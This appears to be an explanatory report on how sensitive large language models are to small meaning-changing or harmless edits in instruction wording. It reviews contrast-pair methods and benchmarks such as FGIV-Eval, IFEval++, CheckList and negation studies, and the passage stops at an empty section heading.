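# Sensitivity of large language models to small changes in instruction wording, and why standard training data rarely teaches it

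## What a small but consequential change of instruction is

Sensitivity to instruction wording is how much a large language model's output changes when someone rewords a request. Some rewordings should matter a great deal. For example, "at least 400 words" and "at most 400 words" differ by one word, but only a text of exactly 400 words satisfies both. Other rewordings should make no difference, such as replacing "at least 400 words" with "no fewer than 400 words". Models sometimes answer a changed request as though it were the old one, and sometimes fail a request that they would have met in different words. Some researchers attribute the first failure to training data, which they say varies the topic and difficulty of instructions but rarely places two nearly identical instructions side by side.

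### How models learn to follow instructions

Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, defines a large language model as a neural network that learns from large text collections to generate text by predicting what comes next. Pre-training, the first stage of training, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In an example from Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Llama 3.1 405B Base was given an unfinished sentence about the US president in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, a string of dates and other stray web text. An instruction-tuned model, such as Tülu 3 405B, has been trained further to treat incoming text as a request. Given the same prompt, Tülu 3 405B answered in two sentences and stopped.

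That further training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect instructions paired with good responses, and the model learns to reproduce each response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Lambert explains that error is measured as in pre-training, but only on the tokens of the response, not those of the instruction. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model from OpenAI. Collections have grown since then, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the recipe of the open Olmo 3 models, lists 2.1 million SFT examples. Of these, 136,833 (roughly one in fifteen) come from a set labelled "Precise IF", for precise instruction following.

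Preference training teaches a model by comparing responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several responses to the same instruction, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the language model then learns to generate responses that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the scoring model and trains the language model on pairs of responses to one instruction, making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. According to Lambert, SFT adjusts predictions token by token, whereas preference training compares whole responses and also gives the model examples of what to avoid. Both RLHF and DPO compare different responses while keeping the instruction the same.

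Newer recipes often add a third stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) adds reinforcement learning after SFT and preference tuning, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a form of reinforcement learning in which a fixed rule replaces the learned scorer. The training prompts for this form include instructions whose requirements a program can check.

Such a requirement is a constraint, a part of an instruction that a response can meet or fail, such as a length limit, a tone or a forbidden word. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, treat the instruction as a set of constraints and ask whether the response satisfies them all. A program can check some constraints by counting words or searching for a comma. A human reader or another model has to judge tone, and judges can disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT followed explicit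 constraints more reliably than GPT-3, its base model. This kind of training therefore improves adherence in general, but the result doesn't show how well a model distinguishes between similar constraints.

### The problem stated exactly

Let x be an instruction and A(x) the set of acceptable responses to it. If x imposes the constraints c₁ to cₘ, A(x) contains every response that meets all of them. Let x′ be an edited version of x. The edit is meaning-preserving if A(x) = A(x′) and meaning-changing otherwise. Two instructions that are nearly identical in wording but require different responses form a contrast pair.

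Under-reaction means answering x′ as if the meaning-changing edit had not happened. The model receives x′ and gives a response that is in A(x) but not in A(x′). A response in neither set is an ordinary failure, and a tester learns little about the edit from it.

Under this definition, under-reaction can occur only when an edit rules out some responses that suited the original instruction. If "at least 500 words" becomes "at least 400 words", every response that suited the first instruction still suits the second, so a model can correctly repeat its old answer. A test made only of edits that loosen requirements would therefore never detect under-reaction. The definition also covers only the output, not its cause. A model asked for at most 400 words may write 430 because it controls length badly, and this still counts as under-reaction because the response satisfies "at least 400" but not "at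 most 400". Comparing the model's answers to both instructions helps identify the cause. If it writes 900 words when asked for at least 400, the bound clearly has some effect, and poor length control is the more likely fault.

Over-reaction is a change in success or quality out of proportion to how much the edit changes the task. Let s(x) be the probability that the model's response to x lies in A(x). In the simplest case, A(x) = A(x′) but s(x) ≠ s(x′): the same responses are acceptable under both wordings, but the model gives an acceptable response more often under one of them. Models commonly choose words with some randomness, so one success and one failure don't show that s differs, and a tester has to estimate s from repeated attempts or from many pairs. The term also covers edits that change the meaning slightly. Raising a word limit from 600 to 610 makes the task no harder, so a drop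 in success after that edit is also over-reaction.

A model that always gave the same output would never over-react to an edit, but it would under-react to almost every edit that ruled out its usual answer. A test that measures only one of these faults can therefore reward changes that make the other worse.

### What single-prompt accuracy hides

Suppose a test contains 1,000 contrast pairs. In each pair, one prompt specifies a one-sentence answer and the other specifies three paragraphs, so no response can satisfy both. A model that always writes three paragraphs, its default answer, passes 50% of the individual prompts. Its paired success, the share of pairs in which it answers both prompts correctly, is 0%. If the test had included only the three-paragraph prompts, as a test drawn from typical requests might, the same model would have scored 100%.

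More generally, if a model passes a share p of the single prompts, its paired success can lie anywhere between 2p − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and p. At 90% accuracy, paired success is 80% if every failure falls in a different pair, and 90% if the model fails both prompts in every pair that contains a failure. At 50% accuracy, it can be anywhere from 0% to 50%, the widest possible range for pairs. Larger groups widen the range at high accuracy. Dong and colleagues use a measure called reliable@k, the share of groups of k similar prompts in which the model passes every prompt. With groups of ten, a model with 95% accuracy can score anywhere from 50% to 95% on this measure.

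The example's figures of 50% and 0% hold only if the two members of each pair have incompatible requirements and the default answer satisfies one of them. If some responses are acceptable for both members, a single answer can pass both, and paired success then overstates how well the model distinguishes them.

### One word in a text message

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing and Assessing Instruction-Following with Fine-Grained Instruction Variants*, illustrate their method with a request for a text message. The user has to pick up a son and wants a short message asking a supervisor for leave. The request ends: "In 20 words. Be polite." GPT-4, the OpenAI model that did the editing, first split it into one background fact (the son) and five smaller instructions:

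1. Write a short text message.
2. Address it to the supervisor.
3. Ask for leave.
4. Be polite.
5. Use no more than 20 words.

GPT-4 then rewrote the fourth item as "Be casual" and reassembled the request with as few other changes as possible. The finished version differs from the original by one word. Four of the five constraints are unchanged, so A(x) and A(x′) differ only in tone.

An invented 20-word reply to the polite request might be "Dear Ms Shaw, may I please leave early today to collect my son? Thank you very much for your understanding." Giving the same reply to the casual request would be under-reaction, because everything in it is right except the tone, which is what changed. A suitable casual reply, also 20 words long, would be "Hey Jo, gotta grab my kid, ok if I head out early today? Will catch up on everything tonight, promise!" A casual reply that ran to 40 words, or forgot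 to ask for leave, would be over-reaction, because the edit changed neither the length nor the purpose.

A third message shows a weakness in the example: "Hi Jo, could I leave early today to pick up my son? Thanks, I'll finish the report tonight from home." Many readers would call it both polite and casual, so a model that sent it every time would pass on both instructions without distinguishing between them. "Be formal" and "Be casual" would have made a clearer pair, because those tones are closer to opposites.

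The example contains a second small change, apparently unintended. The user wrote "In 20 words", but GPT-4's list has "no more than 20 words". A 12-word message satisfies the list but not a strict reading of the original. The wording of the request itself did not change, so the slip did not damage this pair, but it shows how easily a limit can change during paraphrase.

Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for two kinds of modification, one that contradicts the original requirement and one that sets a parallel requirement of the same type. They changed each smaller instruction in turn, leaving the rest alone, and used the results to build FGIV, a collection for training and testing. They argued that earlier methods trained models on progressively harder instructions but overlooked the difficulty of telling similar ones apart.

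### Kinds of edit that change the meaning

The pairs in this table are invented. The last column shows how the two sets of acceptable responses relate when each instruction is read in the ordinary way.

| What changes | Instruction | Edited instruction | Responses that fit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Mention the price in your reply. | Do not mention the price in your reply. | None |
| Bound | Write at least 400 words on sleep. | Write at most 400 words on sleep. | Only texts of exactly 400 words |
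| Number | List three risks of the plan. | List four risks of the plan. | None |
| Exclusivity | Correct the spelling in this letter. | Correct only the spelling in this letter. | All that fit the edited version |
| Exception | Translate every heading. | Translate every heading except the first. | None |
| Order | Put the evidence before the conclusion. | Put the conclusion before the evidence. | None |
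| Permission or obligation | You may include a table. | You must include a table. | All that fit the edited version |
| Object referred to | Translate the question into French and leave the rest in English. | Translate the answer into French and leave the rest in English. | None |
| Tone or audience | Explain inflation to an economist. | Explain inflation to a ten-year-old. | Few, and readers will differ |

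"Around" is a third kind of bound. It excludes responses that are too far above or below the target, and someone has to decide how far is acceptable.

In the rows for exclusivity and permission, what a test can find depends on the direction of the edit. If "may" becomes "must", a reply without a table is an under-reaction, but if "must" becomes "may", replies with and without a table are both acceptable. Similarly, adding "only" to the request about the letter forbids the improvements to grammar and style that the plain request tolerated, so a model that still makes them has missed the edit. Removing "only" makes those improvements acceptable again without requiring them.

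The two instructions in the order row differ only in the positions of two nouns. Any similarity measure that counts shared words and ignores their order would treat the instructions as identical.

Real requests usually combine several constraints, and editing one can change what another requires. Changing "three" to "four" in "List three risks in one sentence each" also raises the number of sentences required from three to four, even though the wording about sentences stays the same. Test designers therefore have to work out A(x′) again from the whole edited instruction.

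### Changes of wording that are harmless

A rewording is harmless when it leaves every constraint unchanged. This is usually true of using synonyms, switching between active and passive voice, changing the greeting, making an obvious typo or reordering independent requirements. For example, "Be polite. In 20 words." means the same as "In 20 words. Be polite." In an example from Dong and colleagues, a request for a "blog post" of at least 400 words about sleep becomes one for a "blog-style article" with the same minimum length and subject. Most of the words around the constraint change, but the program that checks the length needs no adjustment.

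The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much it changes an instruction. If an instruction asks for "at least 400 words", changing "at least" to "no fewer than" replaces both words but keeps the meaning, while changing it to "at most" replaces only one word and nearly reverses the task. "More than 400 words" looks like another synonym, but it excludes a text of exactly 400 words. A strict program would reject that text, though most readers would not notice the difference.

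Whether a small change is harmless depends on context. A typo that turns "not" into "now" alters the request, while capitalization matters only when the instruction is about capital letters. Adding a requirement also changes the request, even when it is compatible with the others, because it shrinks A(x) as defined above. Dong and colleagues also append extra formatting requests to their prompts but check only the original constraints, so that score measures how well a model still meets those constraints after others are added.

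### Earlier versions of the idea

In 2020, before instruction-tuned chat models, two groups developed the method of pairing edits that should matter with edits that should not. They designed it for systems that performed one fixed task, such as deciding whether a review was favourable.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) presented a testing method called CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy*. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one place name with another in a tweet to an airline. The model fails if its sentiment prediction changes. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame" to the tweet should not make the prediction more positive. Both kinds of test come from metamorphic testing in software engineering, and they compare two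 outputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer for either input. Invariance tests detect over-reaction, and directional tests can detect under-reaction, though the "You are lame" test also passes a model whose prediction stays the same.

The same substitution can belong to either type. When the task is to decide whether two questions ask the same thing, changing a person's name in both should not change the answer, but changing it in only one should make the questions different. CheckList also included pairs of questions such as whether it is unhealthy to eat after 10pm and whether it is unhealthy to eat before 10pm. BERT and RoBERTa, two language models of that period, had each scored about 91% on the standard test for this task, but BERT failed on 98% of the before-and-after pairs and RoBERTa on 34%.

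In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits by hand to existing test items, usually changing the correct answer. Each original item and its edited versions formed a contrast set. In one task, which was to judge whether a sentence was true of two photographs, the edits included changing "at least one" to "exactly one". The researchers measured contrast consistency, the share of sets in which a model answers every item correctly, which is the direct forerunner of paired success. On the photograph task, a model called LXMERT answered 76.4% of the original items and 61.1% of the edited ones correctly, but got every item right in only 30.1% of the sets. To check whether the edited items were simply harder, the researchers answered items written by other members of the team for four of the ten datasets.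 Their scores were between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on the edited items than on the originals.

Gardner and colleagues placed the idea in a long tradition that includes the minimal pairs of linguistics, two words that differ in one sound and in meaning. They distinguished contrast sets from adversarial examples, which alter an input so that the model's answer changes although the correct answer does not. In this report's terms, adversarial examples provoke over-reaction, while contrast sets expose under-reaction. Gardner and colleagues acknowledged that failing a contrast set shows that a model's decision boundary is in the wrong place, but passing one doesn't establish that the model would handle untested edits correctly.

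Both projects kept the task fixed and edited the material, whether a tweet, a question or a photograph. An instruction-tuned model receives its task in words, so a tester can edit the task itself. This also changes the scoring. A review is either favourable or not, but thousands of different messages could serve as a polite request for leave, so the tester needs some way of deciding whether a given message qualifies.

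## Benchmarks built from families of similar instructions

FGIV-Eval and IFEval++ are sets of test prompts in which each original request appears in several slightly different versions. FGIV-Eval uses GPT-4 to judge each response, so its requests can include requirements about tone, audience or content. IFEval++ uses only constraints that a program can check, so its scoring is more dependable but covers a narrower range of instructions.

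### FGIV-Eval

Yang and colleagues made FGIV-Eval with a procedure called DeMoRecon, short for decompose, modify and reconstruct. They drew 2,000 instructions at random from Evol-Instruct, an earlier collection in which ChatGPT had rewritten simple instructions into harder ones. GPT-4 discarded those that lacked necessary information, such as a request to summarize a passage the user had not supplied, leaving 1,773. As with the text-message request described earlier, GPT-4 then decomposed each instruction into smaller ones, modified one of them and reconstructed the whole. It repeated the last two steps for every smaller instruction, so a request with four of them produced four variants. To save money, the researchers combined modification and reconstruction in a single prompt, in which they told GPT-4 to write "INVALID" wherever a change made the request unreasonable.

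For the test, Yang and colleagues chose 170 instructions that each contained four smaller ones. The test has 680 instructions, which is four variants of each original, so the originals themselves are not included. Each variant differs from its original in one requirement and from the other variants in two. For example, if one variant of a request for a text message changes the tone from polite to casual, and another changes the limit from 20 words to 40, the two variants differ in both tone and length. Either variant would form a closer pair with the original, but the test doesn't score the original.

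GPT-4 scores each response by reading it alongside its instruction and answering yes or no to whether the response "attempts to address all the instructions". This standard is lenient, since a 24-word message could count as an attempt at a 20-word limit. Because GPT-4 judges each response separately, the score measures ordinary accuracy on edited instructions, not paired success.

GPT-4's own responses scored 95.00%, or 646 passes out of 680. Yang and colleagues also tested six open chat models without any further training:

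| Model | FGIV-Eval score |
|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 73.53% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 64.41% |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 61.91% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 58.82% |
| Orion-14B-Chat | 56.62% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 54.71% |

All six scores rose after training on similar variants. The models are now more than two years old, so the table is a poor guide to current systems. It is also weak evidence about sensitivity, because Yang and colleagues report no scores for the original instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat failed almost half of the edited instructions, but it may have failed just as many of the originals, so we can't tell how much the edits contributed.

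Yang and colleagues came closer to measuring under-reaction in one comparison, where they gave GPT-4 the original instruction and its original response and asked it to change only what the variant required. GPT-4 scored 91.03%, with 27 more failures than when it answered the variants from scratch. Text left over from the old response is a plausible cause, but the researchers did not break down the extra failures.

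GPT-4 wrote the test instructions, answered them and judged the answers, so its 95% may partly reflect agreement with itself. If it misreads an unclear phrase the same way in all three roles, the response passes. It can also interpret an instruction one way when answering and another way when judging. In one published example, a variant of an instruction about a sentence on having a cat could mean either replacing the cat with something opposite or denying that the person had one. GPT-4 and the untuned Llama-2-7B-Chat chose the first meaning, while a further-trained version of Llama chose the second. As judge, GPT-4 rejected the meaning it had used in its own response, and all three responses failed. Yang and colleagues suggest adding a check for clarity, though one example doesn't show how many of the 680 instructions need it.

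In a side experiment, Yang and colleagues tested variants from the same family against each other. They paired each test instruction with GPT-4's responses to all four variants in its family, giving 2,720 combinations, and asked the models whether the response suited the instruction. Without further training, the six open models scored between 53.43% and 71.18%. Only one combination in four was labeled a match, so a model that always answered no would be right 75% of the time. If the reported scores are plain accuracy, all six models did worse than that. Some labels may be wrong, however, because a response written for one variant was counted as a mismatch for the others, even though a single message can, for example, be both polite and casual.

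### IFEval++

Dong and colleagues presented IFEval++ at the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It extends IFEval, a 2023 benchmark of 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint that a program can check. Recent models had little room left to improve on IFEval. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, passed 95.9% of the prompts.

Before building the larger benchmark, the researchers ran a pilot on word limits. They had GPT-5-mini turn 48 suitable prompts from IFEval into templates with two blanks, one for the relation ("at least", "at most" or "around") and one for the number of words. They then filled each template with every combination of relation and multiple of ten from 50 to 800, which made 10,944 prompts. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, gave unstable results across neighbouring numbers. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could turn many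 passes into failures. Results were worst for "around", and the larger Qwen3-32B was unstable too.

The higher limit is no harder to meet, so these failures look like over-reaction. They could also be due to chance, because a small change to a prompt can lead a model to write a quite different text, and a text of roughly 600 words may end on either side of the limit. The pilot didn't include repeated runs of the same prompt, which would show how often this happens by chance alone.

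IFEval++ itself contains 541 groups of ten prompts, each made up of one IFEval prompt and nine variants. A language model wrote three variants of each kind:

- Rephrasings keep the task and every constraint but use different words.
- Distractor additions append a compatible request that the scoring program ignores, such as separating paragraphs with a single blank line.
- Reconfigurations change a constraint's value or relation, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". If the constraint has no adjustable part, as with a demand for JSON (a structured data format), the task changes instead and the constraint stays.

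In this report's terms, rephrasings are meaning-preserving edits, while added distractors and reconfigurations are meaning-changing. But the prompts in a group are not designed to contradict one another, so a single response can sometimes satisfy all of them. In the researchers' example, a model that ignored the differences and wrote the same 450-word blog post about sleep every time would pass the original prompt, the rephrasing, the reconfiguration and the prompt with the distractor. Some reconfigurations rule out the old answer, such as a change in the exact number of bullet points. Overall, though, IFEval++ is better at detecting uneven performance across similar prompts than at detecting under-reaction.

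Automatic rewriting can produce prompts that are impossible to satisfy or that no longer match the scoring program. Dong and colleagues therefore had GPT-5-mini screen every variant, and they included the scoring functions' code in its prompt. They designed this checker to err toward rejecting variants. It caught 898 of 900 planted errors in the set they used to refine it and 2,997 of 3,000 in a further set. They kept generating variants until every group had enough that passed.

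Dong and colleagues also corrected errors in the original IFEval prompts before testing the models. One prompt asked for the letter "o" to appear at least six times, but the scoring program required fewer than six, so a model that followed the instruction failed. Another asked the model to repeat a passage containing commas without using commas.

### How scores fall across ten similar prompts

The researchers tested 46 models, 20 proprietary and 26 open. GPT-5 had the highest reliable@10. It passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it passed all ten prompts in only 78.4% of groups. The table shows four of the models to illustrate the range. Each of the three middle columns covers the original prompt plus three variants of one kind, and all figures are percentages.

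| Model | Original prompt | With rephrasings | With distractors | With reconfigurations | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

Dong and colleagues report falls of up to 61.8%, the figure for Qwen3-0.6B. This is a relative fall; the score dropped 35.8 percentage points, from 58.0% to 22.2%. Because every group includes its original prompt, the relative fall is the share of passed originals for which the model failed at least one of the nine variants. For GPT-5 that share is 18.3%, or about 95 of the 519 originals it passed.

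Models with similar accuracy can differ in consistency. Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th among the open models on the original prompts, with 84.3%, but 7th on complete groups, with 61.6%. Models of the same size can also differ. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 57.1% on complete groups, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, released five months later, scored 71.0%. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to training methods. The comparison doesn't show which part of the training was responsible, so it doesn't particularly support the explanation that the data contains too few similar instructions.

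The gap between accuracy and reliable@10 depends heavily on the type of constraint. For six strong models, the researchers compared the two scores for each type. The average fall was 3.1 points for putting a title in the required brackets, 26.4 points for word limits and 41.0 points for writing entirely in capital letters. On word limits, GPT-5 fell only from 96.0% to 88.0%, while Qwen3-32B fell from 83.1% to 40.0%. Dong and colleagues suspect that the trouble comes from how models process text as tokens. A token does not always correspond to one word, and a model may not have learned which tokens contain lower-case letters. If so, a model may understand an instruction and still fail to carry it out.

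### Separating the effect of wording from chance

GPT-5's fall from 95.9% to 78.4% doesn't by itself prove that rewording had any effect, because a model has more chances to fail in ten attempts than in one. If every prompt were equally hard for GPT-5 and its errors were independent, it would pass all ten prompts in a group about 66% of the time (0.959¹⁰), which is about 12 points below its actual score.

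The higher score also does not prove that GPT-5 is insensitive to wording. Some groups of prompts are harder than others, and a model's failures tend to fall in the hard groups. This clustering raises reliable@10 and can hide real effects of wording.

Running one prompt ten times is a better comparison because it lets difficulty vary from prompt to prompt but keeps the wording fixed. If rewording had no effect on a model's chance of success, the model would pass ten different versions about as often as ten repetitions. Dong and colleagues made this comparison for four open models. The third column below adds the estimate that assumes independent errors and equal difficulty.

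| Model | Original prompt, one run | Estimate for ten | Original prompt, ten runs | Ten similar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.0% | 4% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 20% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 27% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1% | 44% | 85.6% | 71.0% |

Every model did much better than the estimate, so the assumption of independent errors and equal difficulty is badly wrong. For the three Qwen models, more than half of the fall also appears when the same prompt is repeated. For Llama, repetition accounts for 6.5 points of a 21.1-point fall. Across the four models, scores fall 12 to 18 points further with ten similar prompts than with ten repetitions of one prompt, which is the study's best evidence that changing the prompt matters.

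The models always chose the most likely next token for the similar prompts, but chose tokens with considerable randomness for the repeated runs. Some randomness was necessary because a model that always picks the most likely token would normally give the same response all ten times. But it probably lowered the scores for repeated runs, in which case the gap understates the effect of changing the prompt. Dong and colleagues did not publish repeated runs for GPT-5, so we don't know how much of its 17.5-point fall comes from changed prompts.

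The gap also combines all three kinds of variant, and Llama's results suggest that they contribute unequally. Llama passed 88.9% of groups containing an original prompt and three rephrasings. Its score on ten repetitions of the same prompt was 85.6%, and its score on four would be at least that high because passing four is easier. The 88.9% is therefore compatible with rephrasing having no effect. Its scores on groups of four prompts were lower than 85.6% when the variants were distractors (80.0%) or reconfigurations (80.6%). Most of the effect for this model seems to come from edits that changed the request.

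Whether those losses amount to over-reaction depends on the edit. "Around 450 words" is a harder target than "at least 400 words", so models should miss it somewhat more often. A request for blank lines between paragraphs should hardly affect the word count, so extra word-count failures after that edit would be out of proportion. Dong and colleagues attribute the losses generally to added or changed requirements, which make a response harder to plan and carry out. Their published scores don't separate edits that made the task harder from edits that left it about as hard.

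They also tried changing the system prompt, the standing text a developer places before the user's request. Adding a description of an imagined user lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%. A description of a finance manager interested in inventory accounting markedly reduced Qwen3-8B's score but had little or no effect on Llama-3.3-70B's. Telling a model that it was highly skilled at following instructions did not improve its score. The test prompts stayed the same in these runs, so harder constraints did not cause the losses.

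Some of the remaining failures may come from faulty test cases rather than from the models. Dong and colleagues argue that GPT-5's score of 78.4% suggests that most test cases are valid. The score means that at most 21.6% of the groups contain a prompt that is impossible to pass. The true share is probably far smaller, given how well the checker caught planted errors, but the highest achievable score remains uncertain. The programs also check only format, not quality, so a dull or inaccurate blog post of the right length passes.

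### Newer models and related benchmarks

The newest models in the IFEval++ study date from September 2025, and no scores for models released in 2026 had been found by early October 2026. Later models usually did better than earlier ones from the same developer, so GPT-5's result is unlikely to represent the best current systems, though how much they have improved is unknown. The study also found that sampling several responses and keeping one that passes raised scores sharply, so results may depend on how a developer runs a model as well as on the model.

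Few older benchmarks examine similar instructions together. Dong and colleagues reviewed 36 tests of instruction following and judged that only three address small differences between prompts. Two of these, SIFo and PBIF, concern the order of constraints. The third, CoDI-Eval, words constraints in varied ways but does not compare a model's results on related prompts. The review omits FGIV-Eval, although it appeared in 2024 and addresses almost the same question.

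Several projects from October 2026 use related designs. *ReFormBench* (2026) tests how consistently models correct the format of a response when the instruction varies. It contains 5,000 instruction variants grouped by formatting target. Instructions in the same group may specify different values, such as the number of items, and a response counts as correct only if it meets the value in its own instruction. Each instruction also has a witness answer, an example meant to show that the requirements can be met. The benchmark's creators first ran the candidate instructions through ten screening models and discarded those that the models were most likely to satisfy. Failure rates on the remaining instructions will therefore be higher than on ordinary requests, and only comparisons within a group can show how stable a model is.

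*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) groups French inputs in threes, each with an original, a lightly edited version and a heavily edited one. The edits should leave the task unchanged, and two language models screen each version for accidental changes of meaning. A version passes unless there is clear evidence of a problem, which is the reverse of the cautious rule in IFEval++. This keeps more of the natural variation in how people write, but it also raises the risk of including an edit that changes the meaning. A model that answered such an edit correctly would look unstable. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) examines how much success on English instructions that ask for a specific count depends on their phrasing.

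## Small edits that reverse the usual task

In IFEval++, one answer can often satisfy several prompts in a group. Other tests prevent this by changing a few words so that the usual answer becomes wrong. For example, the model must choose an incorrect option, name a city that is not the capital, or solve a famous puzzle whose key condition has changed.

A model that gives the usual answer to an edited task may have missed the edit, may have registered it and then gone back to the familiar answer, or may lack a skill that the edited task requires. To rule out the third explanation, a tester needs the model's score on the unedited task and an edit that demands almost no new skill. Separating the first two requires evidence of what happened before the answer, such as written working or internal probabilities, which can show that the model registered the edit. Most tests don't collect this evidence.

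### One changed line in three ordinary tasks

In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (July 2026), Farajidizaji and Raina gave small models the same questions under two different opening lines, each written in three wordings. The table shows one pair of lines per task, with the sentiment pair paraphrased.

| Task | Standard line | Non-standard line |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | "Answer the multiple-choice question correctly." | "Answer the multiple-choice question incorrectly." |
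| Sentiment | Label the text's sentiment correctly. | Work out the text's sentiment, then give the opposite label. |
| Arithmetic | "Answer the following question correctly." | "Let x be the correct answer. Return 2*x instead of x." |

The researchers tested five versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, ranging from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), with reasoning mode switched off. For each model, they took the items it had answered correctly under the standard line and counted how often it gave the same answer under the non-standard one, which is a direct measure of under-reaction. Each task had three datasets, and the next table gives the failure rate on one dataset per task, averaged over the three wordings.

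| Model | School reading test | Film reviews | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 95.7% | 93.6% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 98.0% | 84.1% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80.7% | 36.8% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.1% | 49.9% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.2% | 8.6% | 1.4% |

On the other six datasets, the largest model's failure rate ranged from 0.5% to 17.7%. The gap between model sizes is even clearer in paired success. The smallest model answered 70% of the reading questions correctly under the standard instruction but met both instructions on only about 3% of them. The largest met both on about 91%.

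Lack of skill is a poor explanation for the multiple-choice failures, because a model that can find the right option only has to name a different one. The 4B model clearly could do this, since it stuck to the right option on only 36.1% of a set of science questions, compared with 80.7% of the reading items. The edit may have less effect in the reading test because a long passage separates the instruction from the question, but the researchers didn't test this.

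The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. The scoring program checks only for the original answer, so a model that tries to double a number and gets it wrong counts as having followed the instruction. The 2B model gave the original answer 24.2% of the time, but it didn't necessarily double the number correctly the rest of the time.

Wording mattered most for the middle-sized models. On sentences from financial news, the 9B model's failure rate averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. With only three values, that implies a gap of at least 80 points between the best wording and the worst. All three wordings asked for the opposite sentiment, so the model reacted too strongly to the phrasing as well as too weakly to the request. The models gave answers without showing their working, and Farajidizaji and Raina acknowledge that their measures show when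 a model fails but not why.

### Negated instructions

In an early test of this kind, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022, *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*) negated the prompts for nine datasets, for example by asking for the "incorrect" answer where the original asked for the "correct" one. Larger versions of GPT-3 and of OPT, Meta's open model family, did better than smaller ones on the original prompts but worse on the negated ones. The average of the two scores stayed near 50% at every size.

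A model that ignored the edit would produce exactly this pattern. If it picks the right option with probability p under both prompts, it scores p on the original and 1 − p on the negated version, so the average is always 50%. The larger models had probably become better at the usual task and still performed it when told not to, rather than becoming worse at negation. Three 13-year-olds who tried a sample of the tasks beat the best method by 31.3% on average. The researchers guessed that negated requests are rare in pre-training text, but they did not check.

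Later models react to negation, but often too weakly. For *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built about 105,000 pairs of prompts that differ only by "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". For example, one prompt might ask for the capital of Spain and the other for what is not the capital of Spain. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Larger models now do better, at least within Google's Gemma 3 family, where the rate fell from 61% at 4 billion parameters to 53% at 12 billion and 37% at 27 billion.

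Lack of skill can't explain much of this, because any other city would have been an acceptable answer to the question about Spain. When models did change their answer, the new one was of the right type at least 87% of the time. They were also more likely to repeat their original answer when they had been more confident in it, even though knowing the answer should make it easier to avoid.

Yoon and colleagues looked inside Gemma 3-12B to find out whether the models had missed the word. They studied an attention head, a component that controls how much the model draws on particular earlier words. The head's attention to words such as "Spain", from which the model retrieves the answer, fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when negation succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. The researchers then doubled the changes that negation had caused in a selected set of neurons, and the model dropped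 its original answer in about 41% of the failed cases. In at least those cases, the negation had affected the model, but too weakly to change its answer.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) supports this reading with a simpler measurement. Most models it tested scored almost perfectly on positive prompts and much worse on negated ones, but the negation consistently moved their probabilities in the right direction. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) similarly describes models that partly suppress what they were told to avoid but still produce it.

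The questions in the Yoon benchmark are odd, which may inflate the failure rates. Someone who heard "What is not the capital of Spain?" might reasonably suspect a slip of the tongue. The researchers screened the questions for grammar and ambiguity, but that does not make them natural. An explicit request for a wrong answer may be easier to follow, since Qwen3.5-27B gave one when asked on more than 95% of the multiple-choice questions whose answers it knew. Negative phrasing can also affect compliance when the requirement stays the same, as *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* found for equivalent versions of one counting rule.

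*Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) describes a robot-control model whose final training used only affirmative commands. The model succeeded in 229 of 250 real-world trials with affirmative commands but only 31 of 250 with negated ones, such as to put the clothes, but not the socks, in a basket. A different training method raised successes on negated commands to 222, so physical skill was not the main obstacle.

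### An instruction undone by the next sentence

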